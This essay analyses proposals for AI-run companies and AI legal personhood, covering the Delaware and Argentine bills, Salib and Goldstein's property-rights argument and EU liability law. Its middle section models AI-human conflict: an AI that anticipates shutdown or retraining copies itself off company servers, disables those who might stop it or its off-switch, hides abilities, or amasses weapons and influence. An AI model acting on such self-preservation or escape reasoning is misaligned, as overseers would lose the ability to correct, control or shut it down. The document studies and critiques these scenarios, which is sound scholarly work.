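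Harbour Tech is also an LLC, so its owners are also shielded from its debts. If Harbour Tech has spent its money by the time the wholesaler wins, the judgment may be worth little. The committee would check Harbour Tech's finances when the company applied, but the continuing duty in the draft is to keep money in the AIC, not in Harbour Tech. A careful wholesaler could ask for a guarantee or proof of insurance before handing over the fish. A passer-by hit by one of Harbour AIC's delivery vans would have had no chance to do that and would have received no disclosure.

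### The case for a visible company

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez build on Nay and Gervais's argument for putting AI agents inside legal entities. An AIC gives an injured customer a named defendant with money, and it gives the state a record of what the AI did. If the United States does not provide this legal form, they expect the activity to move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach.

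Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, made a similar argument in June. He pointed out that Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to its stock-trading platforms, and said that nobody is clearly accountable when an agent's transaction goes wrong. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that it would be irresponsible for a state with so many companies to ignore the subject.

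Callahan's example is weaker than it looks, because Morgan Stanley is easy to find and sue, and existing law generally binds a customer to what their agent does. If Harbour Tech ran the freezers itself, with the same AI but no AIC, the wholesaler could sue Harbour Tech for the full $900,000, whereas an AIC limits the owner's responsibility.

The argument is stronger when an AIC is compared with Bayern's memberless LLC or a program that has its own bitcoin, because a customer would be much better off dealing with the AIC than with either. But someone who wants to hide an AI is unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General. The trial would mostly attract firms that were willing to be visible anyway, so Delaware would learn little from it about firms that were not. The offshore prediction may be right for some firms, but Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez give no evidence for it,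 and a firm that wants only limited liability can already form an ordinary LLC in Delaware.

The best argument for the trial is that courts have hardly any experience of companies in which an AI makes the decisions, and a small number of supervised companies, with capital behind them and full records, would be a reasonable way to get some. That would work only if the state published enough of what it learned.

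### Doubts about the shield

According to Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, corporate law specialist Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would protect its owner as intended. Much in the draft supports her doubt. Apart from the top-up duty, section 81-302 preserves any liability that other law imposes on a member for the member's own conduct. A person injured by an AI-run company can nearly always point to something the member did, such as choosing the AI, setting its goals, deciding how much testing was enough and leaving it running. Whether that conduct was negligent would depend on the case, but the liability shield would not prevent the lawsuit.

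In some respects an AIC would protect its owner less than an ordinary Delaware LLC, which has no statutory minimum capital and whose members need not top it up unless they have agreed to. The AIC's main advantages would be exemptions from state rules and the extra protection against claims that the company was the owner's instrument or agent. For many businesses, these would not make up for the added capital requirements. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem".

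Hoffman also raised nearly the opposite objection, a worry about "outsourcing liability", and Jenkins asked why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Both objections can be right because they concern different owners. A well-funded, cautious company might gain little from an AIC, but one that planned to do something risky with just enough capital to satisfy the Secretary of State could gain a lot if courts read the top-up duty narrowly.

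The proposal's supporters have not explained the liability shield consistently. Patibanda-Sanchez told Bloomberg Law that the state was "not trying to shield liability" and wanted to define where it lands. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to join the trial would be the chance to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield. The draft's text is closer to Zeberkiewicz's account. When a reporter asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough", but that he did not think a company would do that in the real world. Banking is the only business that the draft rules out by name, so the public would depend on the committee and on federal law, which Delaware cannot waive, for protection from other dangerous activities.

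Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that there was no overall plan for dealing with the harm AI-governed companies could do. That criticism is slightly overstated, because the draft requires each applicant to have a plan for failures and lets the state shut down any AIC. But the draft doesn't create a fund for victims or require insurance, so victims could recover only from the AIC's capital and whatever a court can get from the member.

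### Norm Ai and the inquiry in Congress

Norm Ai's role has also raised suspicion. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe a public-private partnership, led by Norm Ai, that is developing the framework for industry to take part. Zeberkiewicz did most of the drafting, and it is unclear how much Norm Ai contributed to the text. The Delaware Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai or what written agreements they had. Norm Ai encodes law and regulation into AI systems, so it could expect customers among companies whose AI managers must follow the law and document everything they do.

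Delaware has a financial interest too. Taxes and fees from companies with their legal home there bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new type of entity would be a huge benefit to those revenues. As Secretary of State, she would also chair the committee, appoint two of its members and set the minimum capital. None of this is unusual in Delaware, which has long earned income from company law, but it is a good reason for outside scrutiny.

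TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reported that James Comer, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware Governor Matt Meyer on 26 October to request documents about the proposal. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, the committee announced an investigation into the initiative's potential for harm and its lack of transparency. The request does not show that either concern is justified, and it does not stop Delaware's legislators from passing the bill. But the complaint about transparency is fair while the state will not describe its arrangement with Norm Ai.

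### Argentina's non-human corporations

President Javier Milei wants to present Argentina as a testing ground for AI, according to Culshaw's *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”* (2026). The bill is also a reform of company law, backed by Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, and automated companies run by AI are one part of it. Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026) reported that it would also move more company business online and reduce the state's role in how companies organise themselves.

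News reports disagree about whether the Argentine bill would give legal personhood to AI itself or to companies that an AI manages. Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026) says the companies would receive it. Culshaw writes that AI itself would, as does Pessarini (2026) in *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*. If the company is the legal person, the AI is in much the same position as the manager of an AIC, whereas an AI that is itself a legal person could perhaps own a house with no company involved.

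Gestión's description is probably the accurate one. In Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026), Daniel Vítolo, who used to run the agency that oversees companies in Buenos Aires, said that the media coverage went beyond what the bill contains and that AI was not yet a subject of law in Argentina. Vítolo would like to go further than the bill and give AI legal personhood in order to regulate it.

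Press accounts of the draft also mention a human representative and a promoter with unlimited liability. A promoter is someone who sets up a company, and unlimited liability means that creditors can pursue the promoter's own property when the company's assets run out. If Harbour Tech had been the promoter of such a company, it would have owed the missing $700,000 even if it had done nothing wrong.

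Such a rule would only partly answer the experts who told the news agency EFE, for which Pessarini wrote, that Argentina would become a "laboratory of artificial impunity". Even with unlimited liability, claimants could recover no more than the promoter has, and a risky company's real backers could pay someone with no money to act as promoter. A capital requirement like Delaware's would help with that problem, and the promoter's liability would help cover losses larger than the capital, so the two rules would work better together than either would alone.

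The bill's best-known critic is Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*. In June he warned against giving legal personhood to companies run by AI and criticised Milei's ideas more broadly. Milei defended the bill in reply. Harari's warning applies most strongly to a company in which no human can step in. A human representative with the power to overrule the AI would address part of his concern, but very little of it if the job were only to sign papers and receive lawsuits.

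Milei seems to enjoy the attention. La Nación's *Milei celebró que hablaran de él en The Economist* (2026) reported that in August he shared an article from *The Economist* that attacked his plan, ironically calling himself a "neighbourhood phenomenon". *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (Abel, 2026) reports that the editor of an Argentine business site suspects the bill owes more to some politicians' and very rich people's fascination with technology than to any real commercial prospect. The Senate was debating the reform in late June, and Abel was still calling it a proposal on 2 October.

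### What the AI gets and what the owner gets

If Vítolo is right about Argentina's bill, neither proposal would let an AI own anything. Delaware's would give an AI authority to run a company and sign on its behalf, under a member who can retrain the AI or close the company. If Luna managed an AIC instead of Andon Market, it would have a recognised position but still could not sue a supplier who took the money and delivered nothing. Argentina's bill would let an AI manage a company that has a human representative, and the AI's authority would depend on what that representative could veto.

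The bills differ more in how they treat the humans. A Delaware member takes the profits, controls the AI, decides when to sue, and has a liability shield of uncertain strength. If the press accounts are correct, an Argentine promoter would have an AI-run company but no shield. Someone who wanted to put an AI in charge of a dangerous business would therefore do better in Delaware, if the committee admitted them.

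## The argument that owning property would give AI systems a reason to cooperate

Delaware's draft bill would let an AI run a company but would not give it property of its own. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, think that sufficiently capable AI systems should own property, mainly for the sake of human safety. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that an AI able to make contracts, own things and sue would gain more from trading with humans than from fighting them. Their argument does not depend on whether such a system deserves rights for its own sake.

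### Why both sides would strike first

The argument concerns AI systems that have goals at least somewhat different from human goals, can plan around what others are likely to do, and are moderately powerful, meaning that they could win a fight with humanity but might lose. Salib and Goldstein considered existing systems too weak to qualify, because their owners could switch them off, but they expect stronger ones fairly soon. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI exactly the goals its developer wants.

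Under present law, the company that makes an AI owns it. If the AI shares 40% of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the owner has a strong reason to switch off or retrain the old system, and the police and courts would help the owner if the AI resisted. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to act first, perhaps by copying itself to computers outside the company's control. But the government would pursue it after a limited escape, so it would do better to disable everyone who might try to stop it. Humans who understood that would want to disable the AI before it could act. The company's incentives make conflict more likely, because it gets the whole benefit of replacing the AI while everyone else shares the risk of retaliation.

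Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with made-up payoffs, where only their ranking matters. "Attack" means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. "Ignore" means pursuing one's own goals. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
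| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better either way, and the payoffs are the same for humans. So both attack and get 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither side could do better by changing its own move alone.

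The result depends on how much an unprovoked attack is worth to the attacker. If it were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, because the victim could hit back or destroy whatever the attacker wanted, each side would do best to ignore the other when it was being ignored itself. Peace would be stable as long as both sides expected it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds a similar threshold in a different model, where no peace is stable unless the AI expects to lose by confronting humans.

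Salib and Goldstein know that other games are possible. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape, which is a sensible way to test a remedy. But they also call conflict the default outcome, and invented payoffs cannot show how likely conflict is.

### Replacing one clash with many small trades

Salib and Goldstein want the law to enforce small bargains between humans and AIs. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If the buyer took the vaccine and withheld the computing time, a court could order the buyer to provide it. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to attack each other would be useless, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it.

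Without a legal remedy, an ordinary sale is a prisoner's dilemma. In one example, the buyer and seller each get 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by cheating, so the sale never happens. If the victim can sue, damages and legal costs leave the cheat and the victim with 2 each. Each side then does better by keeping the bargain, so both keep it.

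Each sale earns each side 3, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack ends the game, while trade can continue, and after 1,667 sales each side has earned 5,001. If both sides expect trade to continue indefinitely, their incentives change.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

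Peace is now an equilibrium, but so is war, because a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. The AI's best choice therefore depends on how much it trusts humans to trade. Suppose it thinks they will do so with probability *p*, and that trade is worth *V* to it in total. It expects *pV* from trading and 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) from attacking. If *V* is 5,001, it should attack unless it is more than 99.9% sure that humans will trade. If *V* is 10,000, it should trade if it thinks the chance is above one in six. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights before AI systems are dangerous. Humans would be giving up free labour that they could easily have kept, which would be good evidence that they meant to go on trading.

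The figure of 1,667 sales assumes that the players value future gains as much as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that players who valued future gains less would generally need more sales. This is too optimistic, because if each sale counts for slightly less than the one before, even an endless series has a finite total. At 3 per sale, that total exceeds 5,000 only if the drop from one sale to the next is below 0.06%. An AI that sold something every day could value a gain a year away at about 80% of a gain today and still prefer peace, but one that sold something once a month would prefer peace only if it hardly discounted the future at all. The same arithmetic applies to the risk that trade will stop, so an AI that expects legislators to repeal its rights next year has much less reason to prefer peace.

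There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These groups could keep benefiting from trade with each other, which may not be true of humans and advanced AI.

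### Why contracts matter more than a right to life

Punishment alone would not deter an AI that already expected humans to shut it down, because it would have nothing more to lose. A law against deleting AI systems looks more promising, but Salib and Goldstein think it would be fragile. In their example, humans may exploit the AI but must treat it better than they otherwise would, which moves a payoff of 1,500 from humans to the AI. This produces a kind of peace, because the AI gets 1,500 by obeying but only 1,000 by fighting, and humans get 3,500 by exploiting it but only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

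But if an unprovoked attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans with less than 3,000. Humans would do better to leave the AI alone, and the AI would then do better to attack. Respecting this right would also make humans worse off each time, so the AI would expect them to abandon it eventually. Trade makes humans richer too, so a promise to continue it is easier to believe.

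The contrast is slightly oversimplified, because a company that owns an AI already gets everything the AI produces and would lose something by paying it. Salib and Goldstein's argument for granting rights early depends on this loss. Contracts benefit both sides only if a paid AI produces enough extra value to cover its pay, or is at least less likely to start a war.

For contracts to work, an AI would also need property rights and the right to sue people who deliberately damaged it. Without property rights, anyone could take what the AI had earned. When the Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism, foreign merchants grew reluctant to trade with Portugal. In *44* (Filan, 2025), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Salib gave the example of a company's chief executive emptying a future model's crypto wallet. If the AI couldn't sue,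 people could also force it to work by threatening to damage it.

Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AI systems should vote. They see politics as partly a struggle over a fixed amount of resources, and think such a struggle would do little for peace. They also note that foreign companies and immigrants can usually rely on their contracts and property without a vote. They would deny AI systems the right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private, since each could suddenly change the balance of power or hide a change in it.

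*Against Coercion* (November 2026) goes further, proposing that an AI have inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computers it needs to exist. That is closer to a right to life than to a right to trade, and it is hard to see how humans could keep an off-switch if AIs had it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI rights in general would not rule out an off-switch, because the law already balances rights against one another and sets procedures for overriding them. This is legally plausible, but it only partly solves the strategic problem, because an AI that expected humans to misuse the switch would still have a reason to disable it. A fair hearing before the switch is used would weaken that reason, so it would help with safety as well as justice.

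### The economic case

Salib and Goldstein have since added an argument about economic growth. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, which summarises the argument, compares company-owned AI systems with serfs and slaves. One study found that Russia's abolition of serfdom raised industrial output by between 39% and 86% and total output by nearly 18%. Unfree workers who cannot keep what they earn have little reason to work hard or invent things, and they cannot move to the job where they would be most useful. OpenAI is unlikely to let its best model work for Anthropic, even if the model would produce more there, and an AI that could make great scientific discoveries might end up answering customers' complaints.

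The drawback is that AI systems would use resources that humans could otherwise have had. If they consumed half of everything, humans would be no worse off once the economy was twice as large as it would have been without AI rights. If the rights made growth two percentage points a year faster, that would take about 35 years.

The comparison with serfdom is the weakest part of this argument. Serfs had their own wants before any lord put them to work, and they got tired. Developers train AI systems to complete tasks, and the systems already write a great deal of software without pay. An AI might shirk if it had goals of its own that its work did not serve, and Windfall Trust's article cites signs of this, such as models that hide their abilities. Wages are therefore one possible remedy for a badly aligned AI, but better training is another, and we can't tell from the Russian figures which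 would work better. The argument that AI systems could move to better jobs is stronger, because even a perfectly diligent AI produces less when its owner keeps it in the wrong job.

Guive Assadi's essay *The case for AI property rights* argues that letting AIs own property would also give companies a commercial incentive to solve the alignment problem. If an AI could keep its wages, the company that trained it would recover the cost only if the AI chose to hand over some of those wages. Companies would therefore have to build AIs that wanted to pay them back. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, take an AI's goals as given.

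An AI could be eager to repay its developer and still be dangerous to everyone else, so this incentive covers only a small part of alignment. Salib and Goldstein also suggest that the law could give developers a share of their systems' earnings. That would make companies more willing to build AI systems with rights, but it would remove most of the incentive Assadi describes, because a developer with a guaranteed share has less need for an AI that wants to repay it.

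### Brensing's two companies

In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), the independent researcher Karsten Brensing proposes a way to start without new legislation. An AI would own assets and make contracts through an operating company limited to a stated purpose. A holding company above it, controlled by a human, could veto the AI's decisions or shut it down. A pilot using limited companies in the European Union is in preparation.

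Brensing calls this "structured cooperation" and contrasts it with approaches that put control first. The proposal is meant for systems that set their own intermediate goals, plan over long periods and have effects that are hard to trace to one human's decision. Brensing accepts that granting legal personhood to an entity that does not deserve it would do some harm, but argues that denying it to one that does could be worse and harder to undo. Brensing therefore favours an arrangement that humans can review and reverse.

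Such a structure would be useful for learning how AI-run companies behave, but it would do little to change Salib and Goldstein's first game. The human can still close the operating company and take back what it owns, so the AI has hardly more to lose than it does now. If the holding company promised to leave the AI's earnings alone except on stated grounds, and an independent director could enforce that promise, the AI would have a real stake but the human would have less control. Brensing's proposal needs more detail on this point, because an arrangement the human can cancel at will is much the same as human control of the AI.

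### Whether an AI has goals that money serves

Property can motivate an AI only if the AI wants something money can buy and will still want it later. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) suggests that giving an AI "property rights" could mean giving it a reward function, the measure of success it is trained to pursue. A bank account in the AI's name would not change its behaviour unless it already had goals that the money could help it achieve.

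Salib and Goldstein can answer that they are concerned only with systems that have long-term goals, and that computing power helps with almost any goal. Assadi gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, which could earn wages to buy them and would have to weigh that option against the risks of a revolution. Assadi admits that some goals leave no room for a bargain, such as those of the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer.

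The argument doesn't cover an AI that badly wants to finish today's task and cares about nothing afterwards. Such an AI might disable its off-switch to finish the task, and the prospect of losing its savings would not deter it. An AI also has little reason to save if a company can retrain it to have different goals next month, because its successor might spend the money on something else. Salib and Goldstein leave open many details of the wrongs an AI could sue for. It matters whether these would include retraining, because a ban on retraining would make saving worthwhile but would also stop developers from correcting dangerous goals.

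### Who enforces the contract

Contracts and property rights are worth little unless someone can enforce them, and courts might not be able to do so against AI systems more powerful than the state. *There is ample opportunity for peaceful and mutually beneficial trade with AIs*, a forum post, points out that the law already protects each citizen from a society that could overpower any one of them. One reader asked how the same laws would bind superintelligent AI systems. The objection is reasonable, because citizens are safe when most other citizens, including the police, want the law to continue. If AI systems became more powerful than people, the law would protect people only if enough of those systems also wanted it to continue.

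In AXRP's *48* (2026), Assadi argues that AI systems that owned property would come to rely on the property system, and so would not rob or kill humans, because that would undermine it. Assadi draws a comparison with Alaska. The other forty-nine American states could take its wealth, about $1 trillion, by changing the constitution and winning the civil war that followed. Assadi thinks they do not mainly because people everywhere would wonder who was next and stop working and investing. The same motive in AI systems could protect humans even after human labour became worthless, a case in which Salib and Goldstein's argument fails.

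Assadi accepts that owning property would not restrain a single AI that had become far more capable than everyone else, and puts the chance of a sudden jump to that position at 5–10%. It also would not restrain AI systems that could coordinate well enough to have no use for property law.

A rule that only AI systems may own property would be another danger, and a historical example Assadi uses suggests that such a rule could last. Under President Jackson, the United States took the Cherokees' land despite its treaties with them. Assadi argues that this hurt the United States by making other tribes less willing to negotiate and worsening the wars against them. But white Americans went on buying land and investing, because they could see that the government was taking land from tribes and had no reason to think it would take theirs next.

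Assadi replies that many kinds of AI will work alongside humans in mixed organisations, so a division between humans and AI systems will not stand out unless humans create it by denying AI systems rights. This reply is good if AI systems are varied and compete with each other, but much weaker if most of them are copies of a few models. Salib and Goldstein say that copies that share the same goals and could coordinate would be best understood as a single decision-maker, and such a decision-maker need not worry that its copies will rob it next.

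### Comparative advantage and the farmer's field

Salib and Goldstein's argument also requires humans to have something to sell. They expect that AI systems will eventually do every valuable job more efficiently than humans, but they think trade could continue because of comparative advantage. In their example, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it because half an hour of her time is worth $500.

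The same can happen with an AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI's goal is to find prime numbers and it is short of computer chips. Each hour of chip time is worth $100 to it. Its servers need four repairs a day, and it can do each one by robot using one hour of chip time. Marta is slower, taking two hours per repair. She could otherwise earn $120 a day picking fruit, which the AI could also do faster.

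Doing the repairs itself costs the AI $400 a day in lost chip time. If it pays Marta $250 instead, it saves $150, and she earns $130 more than she would from picking fruit. The AI could become far more intelligent without ending this arrangement. If better methods made each chip-hour worth $1,000, it could afford to pay her much more.

Marta lives on what she grows in a small field. Now suppose the AI has spare chips but not enough electricity to run them. Solar panels on the field would power ten more chip-hours a day, worth $1,000. If the AI takes the field and Marta starves, the AI gains $1,000 a day and loses the $150 it was saving by employing her, so it is $850 a day better off. Marta still has a comparative advantage in repairs, but her work is worth less to the AI than her land.

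Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of something humans need to live, such as energy, will do best to take it. They hope that a powerful AI would solve its energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors, and become short of chips instead, which humans can live without. That is possible, but the AI might also want land for the reactors, and humans need land to live.

The law could protect Marta if the courts could make theft cost the AI more than $850 a day. The AI would then have to rent the field. It might pay $500 a day, and as long as she could buy food elsewhere, she would be richer than before. A tenant farmer would fare much worse. The landlord could legally let the field to the AI for up to $1,000 a day, and a tenant who earned $250 a day could not match that. Comparative advantage therefore does little for people who own only their labour when they compete with AI systems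 for land or energy, and owning land helps only while someone enforces the owner's title.

### An owner that keeps growing

In a forum discussion of the proposal, *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. Goldstein replied that it depended on whether humans kept an advantage in producing some goods. He added that when some industries become very efficient, spending often shifts towards others that don't, which could include industries that rely on human work.

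This does not fully answer the worry, because wages are only one source of wealth. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of the world's wealth and reinvest it at 10% a year, while everyone else's wealth grows at 3%. After about 70 years, they would own half the world's wealth. An AI does not need to retire, and it has no heirs to divide its fortune. A fund that an AI ran for a human family could grow in the same way. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* calls one version of this future "peaceful human disempowerment", in which humans lose much of their share of wealth and decision-making without any violence.

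Wealth could also make violence more likely to succeed. Salib and Goldstein accept that a moderately powerful AI might use its earnings to buy computers, weapons or political influence until it had nothing to fear from humans. Granting it rights would then have delayed the war and made it worse. They think the rights would still reduce risk on balance, because without them such an AI would attack anyway. This argument depends on the conclusion of their first game, that early conflict is close to certain without rights. If it is not, giving a patient AI time and money could be more dangerous than denying it rights.

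As a remedy, they propose attaching duties to the rights. An AI could lose its property if it improved its own abilities without human oversight or bought weapons or political influence. It would also have to report how it used its computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, since the violation might do no immediate harm. They also suggest making an attack less rewarding by investing in defences, including an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced chips.

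The rule on political influence might not last in the United States if judges extended companies' speech rights to AI systems, which could hire excellent lawyers. Humans would need to enforce the duties while they still had the power to do so.

To reduce inequality, Salib and Goldstein recommend taxing and redistributing large fortunes, whether humans or AI systems own them. But a tax would also reduce what an AI gained from peace. If the tax took half of its earnings, the AI would need 3,334 sales instead of 1,667 before trade was worth more than attacking. A government would have to tax AI systems enough to stop their wealth from outgrowing everyone else's, while leaving them enough that trade was still worth more to them than attacking. If AI systems could grow rich very quickly, there might be no tax rate that did both.

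## The argument from liability: an AI that can be sued

Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to be able to sue. An older argument for AI personhood starts with the people who might want to sue an AI. Suppose a delivery robot swerves into a cyclist, Ines, whose injuries cost her €200,000. The maker tested the robot properly, the shop that used it kept it in good repair, and no engineer can explain why it swerved. The argument has four steps:

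1. Autonomous systems will sometimes cause harm that nobody can trace to a human at fault.
2. The victims should still get compensation, so they need someone to sue.
3. An AI with legal standing and its own assets could defend the case and pay.
4. No other arrangement would do this as well.

The first step describes what is often called a responsibility gap. The argument does not require the AI to be conscious or to deserve anything. The fourth step is the hardest to defend, and supporters often leave it unstated.

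### Electronic persons

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission for new legislation, made the argument famous. Members reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the harder it is to treat it as someone's tool. They doubted that product liability law could handle robots that learned from experience, because a victim had to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. They therefore asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", which would be "responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

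This was the last of six options, and Parliament wanted it only "in the long run". Members agreed that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human. The other options included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and a public register showing which fund covered each robot. Another would have limited the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund, so a liability shield was under discussion from the start. But members also opposed limiting damages for personal injury just because a machine had caused it. Under that principle, Ines could claim her full €200,000, and someone would have to pay the rest if the robot's fund ran short.

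In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter asking the European Commission not to give robots legal personality (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). The signatories included 156 experts from fourteen countries (Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, *AI as Legal Persons*). They called the idea "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and blamed science fiction for Parliament's picture of robots (Cuddy, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, 2018). They also argued that giving robots legal personality could breach human rights law.

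The complaint about science fiction was fair at the time, since the resolution opens with Frankenstein's monster, but it is weaker now that AI agents order goods and run shops. The human rights objection applies best to a legal status modelled on natural persons. Companies have long owned property and defended lawsuits without anyone treating them as human.

### What the European Union did instead

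The Commission did not take up the proposal. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies (2019), an independent panel that the Commission set up, concluded in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* that AI systems did not need legal personality, because existing people and organisations could and should answer for the harm. SCL's *Liability for AI* lists some of the panel's alternatives, including compulsory insurance for technologies that put the public at greater risk and help for victims who had unusual difficulty proving their case. If a system had not kept proper logs, the defendant would have to disprove the victim's claim.

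European law has since treated AI as a product. The EU updated its 1985 product liability rules in 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but will not be liable for money the agent loses. If the robot was defective, Ines will not have to show that the company was careless.

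The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in other cases involving AI, but it later withdrew the proposal. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament. One open question is who should be liable for harm an AI causes during testing, before it is sold. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were split in October 2026 over whether to bring back AI liability rules.

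### Harm without fault

The 2017 resolution contains a good reply to its own argument. Members accepted that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could already be strictly liable for what a robot did, even if they were not at fault. So even if no human is to blame for Ines's injuries, a human or a company may still have to pay for them. When a supermarket's driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the supermarket usually pays, however well it chose and trained the driver. Legislators could make the shop liable for its robot in the same way and require it to carry insurance.

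*Legal personhood for the integration of AI systems in the social context* (Novelli, 2022) gives reasons why such rules might not be enough. The programmers of AlphaGo, which learned to play the board game Go at a professional level, knew how its neural network worked and what data it had trained on but could not predict its moves. A court would struggle to decide what a careful programmer of such a system should have done. Strict liability avoids this question but can put the whole cost on one party. If the maker always pays, it may build fewer robots, and users may become careless. If the user always pays, customers may stay away, and makers have less reason to improve the product. The victim must also prove who caused the harm, which is difficult when a distant supplier of faulty data may have contributed.

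The worry about cost is a reason to divide the costs sensibly, which legislators can do without creating a new legal person. The difficulty of proof is more serious, but personhood would not remove it. In Novelli's scheme, the AI pays for accidents that arise from its own unpredictable behaviour, while humans remain liable for their carelessness. Someone would still have to find out whether an accident arose from the AI's unpredictable behaviour or from human carelessness, and Novelli concedes that this "may not be an easy task".

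Liability law still has gaps. The new European directive does not cover money lost by an AI agent, and ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer. But European legislators chose the directive's scope and could extend it. Making an owner liable also achieves little if the owner has no money, which is a good argument for insurance. An AI with no owner is a harder problem.

### Novelli's functional case

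Legislators let companies hold rights and duties because this was useful, and Novelli thinks they could do the same for some AI systems if it spread the cost of accidents better than existing rules do. This argument for personhood does not depend on what an AI is like inside. Novelli and colleagues call the rationale instrumental because it concerns human interests, not what an AI deserves.

The scheme is fairly modest and would cover only systems that behave unpredictably and could do serious harm. Each would have limited personhood, with more duties than rights, and would appear in a register listing how much money it had. Inspectors would certify technical details such as its error rate. A digital signature would show which copy of the software had acted. Victims would have first claim on the AI's assets, ahead of its backers' personal creditors.

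Developers, producers, service providers and users would all contribute to the AI's assets. The AI could add to them by investing or charging for its work, and it might buy its own insurance. But the money would ultimately come from much the same people as before, since anything the AI earned and kept would otherwise have gone to its owner.

Separate funds also lose one of the main advantages of insurance. Suppose there are 1,000 delivery robots, and on average one of them causes a €200,000 accident each year. An insurer could charge €200 per robot each year, plus its own costs, and use the pooled premiums to pay Ines. If each robot instead had its own €200 fund, Ines would get only €200. To guarantee her full compensation, the owners would have to put €200,000 in every robot's fund, or €200 million in total. If the robots bought insurance, her compensation would come from the insurance rather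 than from the robots' own funds.

Novelli acknowledges that giving each service its own assets would probably be very costly, and that an ordinary no-fault rule might be enough if the accidents were rare. Novelli also allows that compulsory insurance might be preferable, because it spreads costs similarly without giving the AI so much power.

### Whether a fine would deter an AI

A fund can pay Ines whether or not the AI cares about losing the money. But liability is also meant to prevent accidents, and Brakel doubts that taking money from an AI deters it as a fine deters a human. Novelli answers that an AI does not need a conscience to respond to penalties. If it plans ahead and a penalty would hinder its goals, it has a reason to obey the law. This is plausible for a trading agent that needs capital to trade, though the same agent would break the law whenever the expected profit exceeded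 the expected fine.

A more important weakness of fines here is that they are poorly suited to the accidents in the first step of the liability argument, which nobody foresaw, probably including the AI. The robot did not decide that a faster delivery was worth injuring Ines. Better design and testing might have prevented the accident. The developer is in the best position to provide them, but has less reason to do so if the robot's fund pays.

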